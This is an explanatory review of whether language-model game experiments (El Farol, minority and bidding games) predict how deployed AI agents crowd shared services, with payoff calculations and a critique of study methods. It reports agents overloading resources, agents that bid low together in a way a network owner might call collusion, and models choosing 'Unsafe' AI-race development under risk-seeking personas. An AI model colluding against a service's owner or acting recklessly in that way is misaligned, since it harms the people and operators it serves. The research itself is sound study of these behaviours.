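# Do language-model game simulations predict how deployed agent populations behave?

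## What is being predicted, and from what?

In a language-model game simulation, researchers have several large language models play a game with one another, usually for dozens of rounds, and record what the group does. Many of the games come from economics. In one family of them, several players want a resource that cannot serve them all at once. These games interest people who worry about infrastructure, because AI agents already send requests to the same websites, databases and computing clusters, and a game about crowding looks like an inexpensive way to learn what will happen as the number of agents grows.

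In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had groups of three or four models compete for one or two places. In most settings, the groups exceeded capacity more often than players choosing at random would have. Mori and Johnson concluded that such behaviour is not safe enough for infrastructure, which extrapolates a long way from a very small game to a large and disorderly population.

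### The game

A language model on its own produces text. It becomes an agent when software, called a scaffold, runs it in a loop that lets it take actions and see their results. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes the scaffold as carrying out what the model writes, feeding back what happened, and supplying tools and a memory of earlier steps. For example, if someone asks an agent to book a flight, the model writes a search, and the scaffold sends it to an airline's site and copies the reply into the model's input. The model then picks a flight, and the loop continues until the agent has a ticket or reaches an error it cannot get past.

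In a game experiment, the scaffold is minimal. A script gives each model the rules and recent results, each model answers with one of two words, and the script adds up the answers.

The game that Mori and Johnson used is based on El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. In *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, the economist Arthur (1994) imagined 100 people who decide separately each week whether to go. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 turn up. They can't confer, and they know only how many people came in past weeks. Each person keeps a handful of rules of thumb for forecasting attendance and acts on whichever has been most accurate so far.

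Arthur's sample history ends with the weeks 76, 40, 56, 22, 35. Suppose that 30 people expect a repeat of last week (35), 20 see a two-week cycle (22) and 15 extend the recent trend (29). All 65 go because they expect room. Another 20 expect the mirror image of last week around 50 (65), and the remaining 15 see a five-week cycle (76). These 35 stay at home. Attendance is therefore 65, and the bar is too crowded for the people who went to enjoy it. The mirror-image rule happened to be exactly right, so more people will trust it next week, when its forecast will be 35 and all of them will go.

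If all 100 people predict that next week's attendance will match last week's, their shared forecast makes itself wrong. After a week when 35 people came, they all expect 35 again, so all 100 come. The next week they all expect 100, so nobody comes, and the bar keeps alternating between full and empty. In Arthur's computer runs, where people used different rules, average attendance settled at 60, although it kept fluctuating from week to week. Much of the concern about AI agents comes from this contrast, since many copies of one model may well use the same rule.

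In 1997 Challet and Zhang's *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game* reduced the bar problem to an abstract game. In their minority game, an odd number of players each pick side A or side B, and those on the smaller side win. Players learn which side won, but not how many players chose it. Each player holds a few strategies, which are lookup tables that give the next choice for every possible sequence of recent winning sides. In simulations with 1,001 players, the number choosing each side fluctuated less as memory grew from 6 rounds to 10. In one variant, Challet and Zhang kept replacing the worst player with an exact copy of the best until clones filled the population, and the waste became enormous.

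Both games are closely related to the congestion game, in which players choose among resources and what a player gets from a resource depends only on how many players chose it. Roads and servers fit that description fairly well. Both games can be called resource-competition games, meaning that each player gains from using a limited resource only if not too many others use it.

Mori and Johnson told each model the number of players, N, and the capacity, C. They asked it to maximise its total score over 30 to 100 rounds and showed it the attendance figures for recent rounds, typically the last five to ten. A model scored +1 for going when attendance was at or below C, +1 for staying away when attendance was above C, and −1 otherwise. They measured safety mainly by the overload rate, the share of rounds in which demand exceeded capacity.

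For comparison they used a capacity-matching baseline: N players who each go at random with probability C/N, so that expected demand equals capacity. With three players and one place, each player goes with probability 1/3. Overload means that two or three of them go, and the chance of that is

$$3\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^2\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)+\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^3=\tfrac{7}{27}\approx 25.9\%.$$

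This baseline is harder to match than it looks, because a player chasing points would not follow it. Suppose the other two players each go with probability p. Going wins only if both of them stay away, which has probability (1−p)², and staying away wins only if both of them go, which has probability p². The two are equal at p = 1/2, so three self-interested players who all use the same probability will settle there and overload the bar in half of all rounds. Mori and Johnson also reach one-half by maximising the expected number of winners, but they defend C/N as the right reference where overload is dangerous. C/N is a reasonable safety target, but a group that scores worse than this baseline may be reasoning badly or may be roughly following its prompt.

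### The population

A deployed agent population is the many agents, run by different people and firms, that use the same live services at the same time. Nobody keeps a register of these agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is a partial catalogue of 30 prominent products: 12 chat applications with tools (a category in which it includes the coding agent Claude Code), 13 platforms on which businesses build agents for office work, and 5 agents that operate a browser or a whole device.

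Several parties influence what a deployed agent does. One company trains the model, and often another writes the scaffold. An operator, typically a business, sets the agent up and decides what starts it. A user may give it a task. OpenAI supplies both the model and the scaffold for its ChatGPT Agent. HubSpot's Breeze agents run on OpenAI's models inside HubSpot's software, and HubSpot's customers write the instructions and choose the triggers. Neither HubSpot nor the customer can see everything the other contributed. Some workflow agents start whenever an email arrives or a database record changes, and no person is involved during the run.

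*Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026), published in Fortune, collects the available counts of bot traffic. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for millions of websites, found that bots made 57.5% of webpage requests when they overtook humans in June 2026. The French security firm Thales put the bot share of traffic at 53% and dated the crossover to 2023. Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* (2026) calls the shift "agent traffic", although the total includes every kind of bot. Crawlers that gather training data still account for 67.5% of AI-driven traffic, according to figures that Osmonbekov cites from the security firm HUMAN Security. Agents that click links and fill in forms account for a smaller share, though the firm found that their traffic had grown by 7,851% in a year. The payments company Stripe says agents already issue 70% of the commands that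 access data through its programming interface.

These counts are all uncertain because some agents look like human visitors. Six of the 30 products in the index identify themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser.

The last part is the service that receives the requests. Unlike a bar with a fixed number of stools, many services have a rate limiter, which refuses or delays requests above a set rate. Anthropic's *Our approach to rate limits for the Claude API* describes one that limits each customer organisation's requests per minute and the amount of text going in and out. A request above the limit returns an error that includes how long to wait. Anthropic's *Rate limits* documentation adds that the system may enforce 60 requests a minute as one request a second, so a short burst can fail even when the minute's total is within the limit.

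Owners of services also respond to demand. In *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design*, Polenakis, Kastampolidou and Andronikos (2026) object that the venue is passive in El Farol, the minority game and the games derived from them, whereas real bars charge more on busy nights and cloud providers add machines and change their prices.

| | El Farol experiment (Mori and Johnson) | Deployed agent population |
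|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | 3 or 4, fixed | Unknown and changing |
| Action set | Go or Stay | Searches, clicks, file edits, database updates, calls to other software |
| Feedback | Exact attendance and a score after every round | A result, a delay or an error |
| Knowledge of capacity | The prompt states N and C | Operators can look up their own quota; total capacity and the number of other users usually stay hidden |
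| Objective | Maximise total score | Finish a task |
| Timing | Everyone chooses at once, for 30 to 100 rounds | Each agent sends requests when its task or trigger calls for them |
| Who can change the rules | Nobody during a run | The service's owner, the model's developer, the scaffold's developer, the operator |

The row on objectives probably deserves the most attention. In El Farol, each player decides only whether to use the resource. A deployed agent is trying to process an invoice or fix a bug, and the load it puts on a service is a by-product.

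### What would count as a prediction

External validity is the degree to which a result found in one setting holds in another. As an example, Reid and colleagues ask whether an agent that acts greedily in a stylised prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each do better by betraying the other, would also be greedy in a complicated negotiation over real resources. They have doubts because toy games offer few actions, run for a short time and give the agent neat, structured feedback. These reasons largely apply to El Farol too. They recommend starting with simulation, then testing in an isolated but realistic environment, then running a small pilot, and then deploying with monitoring.

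A simulation's result can carry over in one respect and fail in another, so it does not make much sense to ask whether the simulation is externally valid overall. Forecasts about agents overloading services come in at least four grades.

The weakest claim is that a certain failure is *possible*. For example, agents that each behave sensibly can together overload a service. One clear case is enough to show that a failure is possible in the setting where it occurred. Extending the claim to deployment requires arguing that the same conditions exist there and that no mechanism, such as a rate limiter, reliably prevents the failure.

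The next kind of prediction is about *direction*, or which way a change moves the outcome. For example, one might predict that moving every agent to the same model makes overload more frequent, or that adding random delays makes it rarer. Such a prediction can hold even if the game is very unrealistic, provided that the same mechanism operates outside the game and no stronger effect there pushes the other way.

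A forecast of *size* gives an amount, such as a doubling of overload. Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying a failure rate seen in simulation by a safety factor, using a larger factor when confidence in external validity is lower. This only makes sense if the simulation and the deployment measure the same quantity. It could work for a careful replica of one company's system. In a game about a bar with three customers, it can give impossible results, because doubling a 60% overload rate gives 120%.

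The most demanding grade is *time and place*, which means predicting which service will fail and when. This requires current facts about a particular service and its users, including its spare capacity and any software update due that week. An abstract game doesn't contain those facts, although it might help a forecaster decide which ones to collect.

### The case for the experiments, and the case against

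Researchers also use language models to stand in for people in simulated surveys and simulated towns. The usual objection is that a model is not a person, and its behaviour in the simulation may reflect how people write about a situation more than how they act in it. This objection doesn't apply to experiments about AI agents, because the experimental subject is a language model and the deployed agent is built around one. In the best case, both use the same version of the same model.

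The resemblance extends to the variety within the population, or the lack of it. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents in their index depend on three model families, GPT, Claude and Gemini. If models from one family reason alike, their choices may be correlated, and Mori and Johnson show what correlation does to total demand. Let N agents each request a resource with probability p, and let ρ be the correlation between any two agents' choices. The variance of total demand A is then

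$$\mathrm{Var}(A)=Np(1-p)\,[1+(N-1)\rho].$$

With three agents and ρ = 0.1, the bracket equals 1.2 and has little effect. With 1,000 agents, it equals 100.9. If each of those 1,000 agents requests a place half the time, average demand is 500, with a standard deviation of about 16 if the agents are independent and about 159 if they are correlated. Small experiments therefore don't necessarily exaggerate the problem, and a three-player game would understate it if the correlation were real and held at scale.

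The main argument against the experiments is that their setting differs from deployment. Nearly every row of the table lists a difference that could alter the result, and some of these are differences in the agent itself. An agent is a model plus a scaffold, and the game includes only the model. Reid and colleagues warn that rewording a prompt or adding one tool in effect produces a different agent. By that standard, a model that answers Go or Stay is quite a different agent from one that files expense claims, even if both have the same weights.

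The value of ρ in the formula also depends on the setting, so it is not a fixed property of a model. In the game, all the players read the same attendance figures and answer the same question at the same moment, which is close to ideal for making similar reasoners act alike. Deployed agents mostly work on different tasks, start at different times and see no common figure. They would need some shared signal to act in sync, which an outage that hits all of them at once might provide.

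## What have the resource-competition experiments found?

In *How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs?* (2024), ten copies of GPT-3.5 played 20 rounds of El Farol, one of several games in the study. The model mostly reacted to the previous round's result, and its play fluctuated more in El Farol than in games where past results are a better guide.

Besides Mori and Johnson's bar experiment, four later studies supply most of the evidence on models that share a resource. *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (Takata, Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) put 20 agents on a map with a bar in the middle and let them talk to one another. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) varied the capacity in a game between seven very small models. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) had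 agents bid for shares of a network. *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) mixed a stronger and a weaker model in the minority game.

| Study | Models | Players | Length | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mori and Johnson | Small: GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku. Large: GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 or 4 | 30–100 rounds, 43 runs in all | Choose Go or Stay and maximise a score |
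| Johnson | GPT-2, Pythia and OPT models | 7 | 500 rounds, 20 runs per setting | Continue a list of digits |
| Chong and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 11 | 100 rounds, 1–3 runs per setting | Pick the side that fewer players pick |
| Takata and colleagues | GPT-4o | 20 | 1,000 steps, 10 runs | None: the agents move, talk and keep notes |
| Yao and colleagues | Gemini Pro | 2 or more | 10 rounds in the bidding game | Bid for a share and maximise profit |

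### Two yardsticks for overload

Mori and Johnson's main results come from games with four players and two places. Groups of large models exceeded capacity in 72.5% of rounds and groups of small models in 53.8%, compared with 31.25% for the capacity-matching baseline.

With these numbers C/N is 1/2, so the baseline amounts to four players who each toss a fair coin. The coins can land in 16 equally likely ways. Exactly three players go in four of those ways and all four go in one, so

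$$P(A>2)=\frac{4+1}{16}=31.25\%.$$

However, against three coin-tossers, a player who cares only about its own score would go every round rather than toss a coin. Going wins if at most one of the others goes, which happens half the time, while staying at home wins only if all three go, which happens one time in eight.

If all four players work this out, they all go more often, and going becomes less rewarding. They reach an equilibrium, a point at which nobody gains by changing behaviour alone, when going and staying win equally often. For a player facing three others who each go with probability p, this means

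$$(1-p)^3+3p(1-p)^2=p^3.$$

The left side is the chance that at most one of the three goes, and the right side is the chance that they all go. The equation simplifies to p³ − 3p² + 1 = 0, and its only solution between 0 and 1 is p ≈ 0.653. Four players who each go with that probability overload the bar in

$$4p^3(1-p)+p^4\approx 56.8\%$$

of rounds. Mori and Johnson don't do this calculation for four players, but it follows directly from their payoff rule.

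As in the three-player game, rational but selfish players would overload the bar almost twice as often as the baseline, so exceeding the baseline is not in itself a defect. The small models overloaded the bar 53.8% of the time, slightly less often than selfish players would. Only the large models exceeded the selfish players' rate, by about 16 percentage points.

The equilibrium figure also depends on everyone using the same probability of going. If two players always go and two always stay at home, nobody can do better by switching, and the bar is never too full. Nobody can do better by switching when three always go and one always stays either, but the bar is then too full every time. The rules of the game alone are compatible with any overload rate from 0% to 100%. Some agents in the experiment drifted towards fixed roles. Mori and Johnson describe a cautious group whose longest spell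 without the resource averaged 73.5 rounds, including three agents that never obtained it in 100 rounds.

### Scarce and plentiful capacity

Johnson varied the resource's capacity from one place to six and found that the ranking of populations by overload rate reversed as capacity grew. When fewer than about half of the seven agents could fit, populations with diverse models and learning overloaded the resource more often than the simplest population did. When more than half could fit, they overloaded it less often, with rates close to zero.

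These agents work very differently from the ones in Mori and Johnson's bar. The six models (one of them appears twice) have between 124 and 410 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, which makes them tiny by current standards. Each model reads a list of recent demand figures, such as "3,1,2,4,", and assigns a probability to every possible next digit. Ordinary code does the rest. It adds up the probabilities of the digits from 0 to C, which gives a forecast L of the chance that the next round will have room. Each agent also has a disposition d between 0 and 1, and the code makes it request the resource with probability

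$$dL+(1-d)(1-L).$$

An agent with d = 1 follows the forecast, and an agent with d = 0 does the opposite. If the forecast is 0.4, the first requests the resource 40% of the time and the second 60%. In the versions with learning, the code adjusts d as the game goes on. The most elaborate version also sorts agents with similar dispositions into tribes.

The learning versions start with dispositions spread evenly from 0 to 1, which probably explains much of the result. The seven dispositions add up to 3.5. If the language models agree on a forecast L, expected demand is 3.5L + 3.5(1 − L), which equals 3.5 whatever they forecast. In practice, the models' forecasts differ somewhat and the dispositions shift with learning, but Johnson reports that average demand in the version with tribes stayed around three or four and did not rise with capacity.

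Seven people tossing fair coins would also produce an average demand of 3.5. Their overload rates are easy to calculate and to compare with the capacity-matching baseline:

| Capacity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (go with probability C/7) | 26.4% | 32.1% | 34.7% | 35.9% | 36.0% | 34.0% |
| Fair coins (go with probability 1/2) | 93.8% | 77.3% | 50.0% | 22.7% | 6.3% | 0.8% |

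In the version with tribes, Johnson measured 91.5% overload at a capacity of one and close to zero when capacity was plentiful. Agents that decide by coin flip also go from worse than the baseline to better than it as capacity rises from three to four, which is where Johnson found the crossover. This reversal would appear in any population whose demand stays near half its members regardless of capacity, whether or not it contains a language model. Coin flips don't explain the smaller differences between the versions with and without tribes.

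The claim that model diversity increases overload under scarcity is even weaker. Johnson labels the simplest population "identical LLMs", but it is the capacity-matching baseline and contains no language models. Comparing it with a diverse population therefore compares well-calibrated random choice with language models. Among the populations that learn, the identical agents did worst under scarcity by Johnson's calculation, so diversity seems to have helped there.

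Johnson also reports that some individuals benefit while the system fails. When the resource had one place, agents in tribes that followed their forecasts won 84.2% of rounds. But an agent also wins by holding back during an overload, and demand stayed within capacity in only 8.5% of rounds, so these agents won at least three quarters of all rounds without using the resource. In one of Johnson's examples, medical devices on a hospital ward share a wireless channel. A monitor with this record would hardly ever send its data.

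### Do stronger models do worse together?

Mori and Johnson conclude that more capable models overload a shared resource more often, and Johnson cites their result in support of the same idea. But their comparison doesn't isolate model size, because the 43 runs also varied in the number of players, the capacity, the personality that the prompt gave each model and the source of randomness. In some runs, for example, the script reversed 15% of the models' choices. They acknowledge that personalities and randomness may have differed between the large-model and small-model runs. In their data, personality alone can move the overload rate by more than 60 percentage points, so a few extra optimists among the large models could produce the whole 18.7-point gap between large and small models. They give no margin of error for either figure.

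The 72.5% figure also conflicts with another result in the same paper. Mori and Johnson calculated each agent's overload contribution, the share of rounds in which that agent went and the bar was too full. The bar has two places, so an overload requires at least three of the four agents to go. If that happens in 72.5% of rounds, the average contribution must be at least 0.725 × 3/4, or about 0.54.

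They then sorted all 154 agents into three types with k-means, an algorithm that divides data into a preset number of groups. (The paper's abstract calls these types "tribes", although the agents couldn't communicate and the algorithm grouped them across separate games.) Of the 20 large-model agents in four-player games, 19 were in a type with 42 members and an average contribution of 0.206. The 20 agents' average contribution was therefore at most about 0.48, the value if the other 23 members of that type contributed nothing and the twentieth agent contributed in every round.

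The two figures can't both be right if they describe the same runs, and Mori and Johnson do not reconcile them. They may come from different runs, or 72.5% may instead be the share of rounds without an overload. An average contribution of 0.206 allows overload in at most 27.5% of rounds, which is exactly what remains after subtracting 72.5% from 100%. This second explanation is a guess from the arithmetic and could be confirmed only by checking the run logs. If it is correct, the large models did slightly better than the baseline.

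Chong and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison. Every agent received the same neutral prompt, which listed the last three winning sides and the agent's own recent choices and score. An agent gained a point for being in the minority and lost one otherwise. The researchers varied only how many of the 11 agents were Gemini 3.1 Pro; the rest were Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They analysed the last 50 of 100 rounds.

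A single Pro agent outscored the Flash-Lite agents by 0.11 points a round, but the standard error is 0.13, so the advantage may not be real. Two or three Pro agents had no advantage (−0.02 and −0.04), and six did worse than the Flash-Lite agents by 0.33. The loss with six is more certain, but it needs little explanation. Six is a majority of 11, so six agents that tend to choose together will tend to lose, whatever their reasons. Chong and colleagues calculate that a shared rule that ignores the rest of the crowd would produce a gap of −0.28, almost the same as the −0.30 they expect from a rule that correctly takes the crowd into account.

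In populations made up of a single model, 11 Flash-Lite agents lost an average of 0.26 points each per round, and 11 Pro agents lost 0.40. Some average loss is unavoidable because at most five of the 11 can win, and agents choosing by fair coin flip would lose 0.25. Flash-Lite, the weaker model, therefore did about as well as chance, and Pro, the stronger one, did clearly worse, although the Pro result is based on two runs.

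The pattern doesn't seem to hold in general. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), nine agents each had one job to finish and one round left before the deadline. Server A had just recovered from a failure and could process six jobs, and server B could process two. The official status report still listed A as down, but every agent saw a record of a successful request there. The group could finish eight jobs by, for example, sending seven requests to A and two to B.

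Four of the five models that Ezaki and colleagues tested sent nearly every request to A, the larger server, and finished about six jobs. Two of these models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, ran with little or no step-by-step reasoning. The other two, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, reasoned at medium effort and did no better or worse. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite instead sent 147 of its 216 requests to the smaller server and finished 4.88 jobs on average. All five models overloaded one server and left room on the other, so the problem was how they divided their requests rather than whether they demanded too much or too little.

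### Acting alike

Mori and Johnson attribute the overloads to correlated choices among similar models, but their measurements give this little support. They computed an index of diversity for groups of three players with the same personality. The index equals 3 when the players' choices are uncorrelated and 1 when perfectly correlated. The groups scored between 2.88 and 2.98, which implies a typical correlation of only 0.06 to 0.14 between two players. A control group of coin-tossers scored lower, at 2.80, presumably by chance.

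The group of optimists overloaded the bar in 89% of rounds because its members nearly always went. Three independent players who each go four times in five would overload it just as often. A uniformly high request rate raises a service's average demand, which its operator can see and plan for, whereas synchronised requests produce surges that don't show up in the average.

The minority game provides better evidence of real correlation. When all 11 agents were Gemini 3.1 Pro, Chong and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.16 between two agents' choices. That multiplies the variance of demand by 1 + 10 × 0.16 = 2.6, and they measured 2.59. The Flash-Lite agents showed no correlation.

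Ezaki and colleagues showed how such a pattern can arise without contact between agents. Their nine agents received identical prompts and couldn't see one another's choices. The researchers estimated how often each model chose A, B or neither in response to a given prompt, then predicted the number of finished jobs by assuming that the agents chose independently. Across the 34 conditions in which choices varied at all, these predictions were off by an average of 0.056 jobs. The agents crowded onto one server because the shared prompt made each of them more likely to choose it.

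If that is the cause, giving the agents different inputs should help, and for some models it did. Ezaki and colleagues added a random number to the prompt without saying what it was for. When every Sol agent in a group saw a different number, the group finished 7.25 jobs on average, up from 6.00. When they all saw the same number, the average fell to 5.12. The share of requests sent to server A was nearly identical in the two cases, so the gain came from agents in the same group choosing differently. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite improved similarly, but Haiku still sent every request to A. In the minority game, private random numbers lowered the correlation among Pro agents in two of three mixed populations, but the Pro agents did not regain their advantage.

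Shared information can also make all the agents in a group act alike. In a version with no failure, Ezaki and colleagues gave 16 Luna agents one job each and showed them how many requests each server had received in the previous round. In all 12 groups, every agent first went to server A, which served six. The ten that A turned away all switched to server B, which served two, and the remaining eight all returned to A. Agents finished the jobs sooner when they couldn't see the counts, because those that A rejected mostly tried A again. This is close to Arthur's imaginary town where everyone uses the same forecast, except that the agents are real models and choose between two servers instead of deciding whether to go to a single bar.

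The same difficulty appears in shorter games. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) reports that two copies of a model tend to do well when they need to pick the same action and poorly when they need to pick different ones. In one prompt from *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), a model names any city in the world and is rewarded only if an identical copy names a different one. Chong and colleagues summarise an experiment of this type in which copies of 16 models still matched 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people.

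People also manage crowding better than GPT agents in at least one traffic game. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) found that groups of 20 people choosing between two roads averaged about 62 minutes per journey, the same as if they had chosen by tossing coins. Groups of 20 GPT agents averaged 73 or 96 minutes, depending on the traffic message they received. The people's habits varied more than the agents' did. Some people consistently took the road that had been quieter the day before, and others consistently avoided it.

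### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement between the five main studies comes from differences in how they reward restraint. Under Mori and Johnson's payoff rule, a cautious player gets no credit for keeping the system within its limits, because a player who stays at home loses a point whenever there is room. Takata and colleagues gave their agents no score. In Yao and colleagues' bidding game, restraint is well rewarded as long as the other players also hold back.

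Takata and colleagues reached a milder verdict on El Farol than Mori and Johnson did. Their agents moved around a 50-by-50 grid. At each step an agent could stay put or move one square, send a message to anyone within five squares, and write a short note to itself for later. The bar counted as crowded once 12 of the 20 agents were inside, but the prompt didn't mention that number, and agents in the bar were told only whether it was comfortable. Although the agents weren't told to visit the bar, most headed there, and in all ten runs attendance settled slightly above 12.

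A bar that constantly holds 13 people when 12 is already too many has a terrible overload rate, because it is always overloaded, but it does rather well on the size of the excess. Mori and Johnson's headline figures measure how often capacity is exceeded, but not by how much. Which measure matters depends on the service, since a small excess slows some services a little and stops others from working.

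The map probably steadied attendance as well. An agent in the middle of the bar needs several steps to walk out, so the bar cannot go from full to empty in one round, as it can when everybody chooses Go or Stay at the same time. Agents also faced no penalty for remaining in a crowd. Those inside chose to stay put in 76.5% of steps when the bar was comfortable and in 42.4% when it was crowded. The agents that had been inside longest when the bar first became crowded were the least likely to leave.

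Yao and colleagues found that agents tend to cooperate, in apparent contradiction to the other results, but the network in their game cannot be overloaded. Agents bid for a fixed capacity, and each receives a share in proportion to its bid. If two agents each value the whole capacity at 2, then in equilibrium both bid 0.5, and each gets half the capacity, worth 1, for a profit of 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half and the profit rises to 0.9. Cooperating agents in this game pay less for the same amount of the resource, which the network's owner might well consider collusion, but they don't reduce the load on the network.

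How much the agents cooperated also depended closely on their instructions. When Yao and colleagues told agents to consider only the current round, the agents moved to the equilibrium. When told simply to maximise profit over all rounds, agents changed their actions slowly, and the result depended on their random first moves. The bidders that reached the best joint outcome had a prompt that explained why everyone gains from lower bids, suggested bidding low as a signal, and advised punishing anyone who took advantage. These bidders were following advice, so they didn't discover cooperation unaided.

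Yao and colleagues also tested how much agents need to see of one another's actions. In groups of more than two, agents kept cooperating when each could observe every other agent's individual actions. When they saw only the total, they became somewhat erratic, even though the total is all an agent needs to work out its own payoff. This result bears more directly on crowding, because players in El Farol only ever see the total.

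## How much do the results depend on the wording of the prompt?

In game theory, two descriptions with the same players, available actions and payoffs are the same game, and a rational player would play both in the same way. A language model may not, because its answer depends on the whole prompt, and the payoffs are only a few sentences of it. The names of the actions, the character that the prompt assigns and the layout of past results can each make one answer more likely, even if the payoffs stay the same.

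People are sensitive to wording too. *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (Lorè and Heydari, 2023) cites an experiment in which people made different choices depending on whether researchers presented a game as a Wall Street venture or a community project.

Prompts for the same game can differ in four main ways. The *cover story* is what the game is supposedly about, such as a bar or a power grid. The *persona* is the character the model should play. The *order and format* of the information can change while the content stays the same, as when a paragraph becomes a bulleted list. The *stated goal* is what the model should maximise, and over what period.

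A model should take personas and goals into account, as any good assistant would, because they indicate what the user wants. It has no good reason to play differently when a prompt uses a bulleted list, since that formatting doesn't change what the user is asking for.

### Personas and goals

Changing the personas produced the widest range of results in Mori and Johnson's experiment. In some of their games with three players and one place at the bar, all the players had the same persona. Risk-averse groups overloaded the bar in 25% of rounds, contrarians in 70%, trend-followers in 81% and optimists in 89%.

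These personas are close to direct instructions about whether to go. Mori and Johnson told the risk-averse players, "When in doubt, you prefer to stay home." They told the optimists to expect that the bar "won't be too crowded", a forecast the players were supposed to make themselves. If three players choose independently and each goes with probability p, they overload the bar with probability 3p² − 2p³. The overload rates of 25% and 89% then imply that risk-averse players went about 33% of the time and optimists about 79%, more than twice as often.

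Mori and Johnson ran no all-neutral group in this setting, so it is hard to say which of these groups is closest to how the models behave by default. They tried minor rephrasings of the personas in pilot runs and saw consistent tendencies, but they give no figures. They also acknowledge that the types of agent they found may partly be artefacts of their exact wording.

Even a clear persona can have a surprising effect. Three contrarians who each try to do the opposite of the others can easily end up doing the same thing instead of spreading out. Over half of the contrarians in the whole experiment belonged to the type of player that went most often, in about 85% of rounds. Mori and Johnson suggest that a run of crowded nights led them to expect a quiet one.

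*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) found similarly large effects in a different game. Models played companies racing to develop AI. In each round, a company chose Safe or Unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster, but each use raised the chance that the company would lose everything if it won the race. Switching from the most cautious of six personas to the most risk-seeking raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points, depending on the model.

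The order of the models also changed. GPT-5.6 Terra chose Unsafe least often of seven models under the most cautious persona, but came within 1.3 points of the highest rate under the most risk-seeking one. A ranking of models by recklessness, or by how much they overload a bar, may therefore hold only for the persona the researchers used.

The goal stated in the prompt has a comparable effect on the results. Yao and colleagues link the cooperation in their bidding game to a goal that covers many rounds and to context showing that the game is not zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain need not be another's loss. When the prompt left out how long the game would last, the agents seemed to switch at random between short-term and long-term play, in ways that depended heavily on the model.

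Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, changed only what players knew about the length of the game. Two agents chose between attacking and doing nothing, and the game ended at the first attack or after ten periods. An attack ended 65% of games when the prompt described the number of periods as unknown, and all of them when it gave the number as exactly ten. This fits the textbook argument that players have no reason to hold back in the last period, therefore none in the period before it, and so on back to the start.

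*FAIRGAME* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Agents generally cooperated more when they knew the number of rounds, unless both had a selfish persona. The two studies used different games and different models, so it isn't clear which difference reversed the effect.

### Cover story, order and format

In an early study, Lorè and Heydari compared how much the setting described in the prompt and the game itself affected models' choices. They combined four two-player games with five settings, such as a summit between heads of state and a chat between friends, and ran each combination 300 times per model. They used dominance analysis, which refits a statistical model with every combination of predictors to measure how much each predictor improves the fit on average. The setting mattered more than the game for GPT-3.5 but less for GPT-4.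 Still, GPT-4 always cooperated when the players were friends, even in the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting earns a player more points whatever the other player does.

Later evidence is mixed on whether better models are less influenced by the story in the prompt. Buscemi and colleagues retold the prisoner's dilemma as a story about survivors of a plane crash, and cooperation stayed high. They also ran their games in five languages, with native speakers editing the translations. Penalties in the prisoner's dilemma were generally lower in English, and Mistral Large was the least consistent across languages. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) extended this work to games with more players, and Mori and Johnson summarise it as showing that language can matter as much as the choice of model.

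Pham and colleagues presented their AI race game through eight different stories without changing the rules. A small Qwen model never chose Unsafe in the technology story, at any level of risk, but chose it up to about a third of the time in others. The researchers also replaced the words "Safe" and "Unsafe" with the letters P and Q. Play in six of the stories differed from play in an abstract version of the game when P meant Safe, but in none of them when Q did.

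However, this model had largely lost track of the race. In a comprehension test that accompanied the stories, it updated the state of the game correctly only 12.5% of the time. A model that cannot follow the game can respond to little except the surface features of the prompt, so the result is weak evidence about models that can follow it.

In another test, Pham and colleagues added a card showing what each combination of choices would yield in the current round, which an agent could have worked out from the rules. The share of Unsafe choices rose from 52.0% to 60.8%, although the margins of error overlap. Only 3.3% of first-round choices changed, so most of the difference built up as early choices affected later rounds.

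The format of a prompt can greatly change how stronger models behave. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of a model the persona of a strategic player who wants to maximise its long-term payoff. Two copies of GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of rounds of a prisoner's dilemma when the persona was written in ordinary prose, but in only 23.0% when it was written as a bulleted list. The two versions have almost the same content, though the list turns some clauses into separate commands, which might give them more force.

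Ye and colleagues also varied the description of the game and the layout of past results. The table gives the largest difference in cooperation between any two versions, in percentage points.

| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the persona | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Description of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
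| Layout of past results | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

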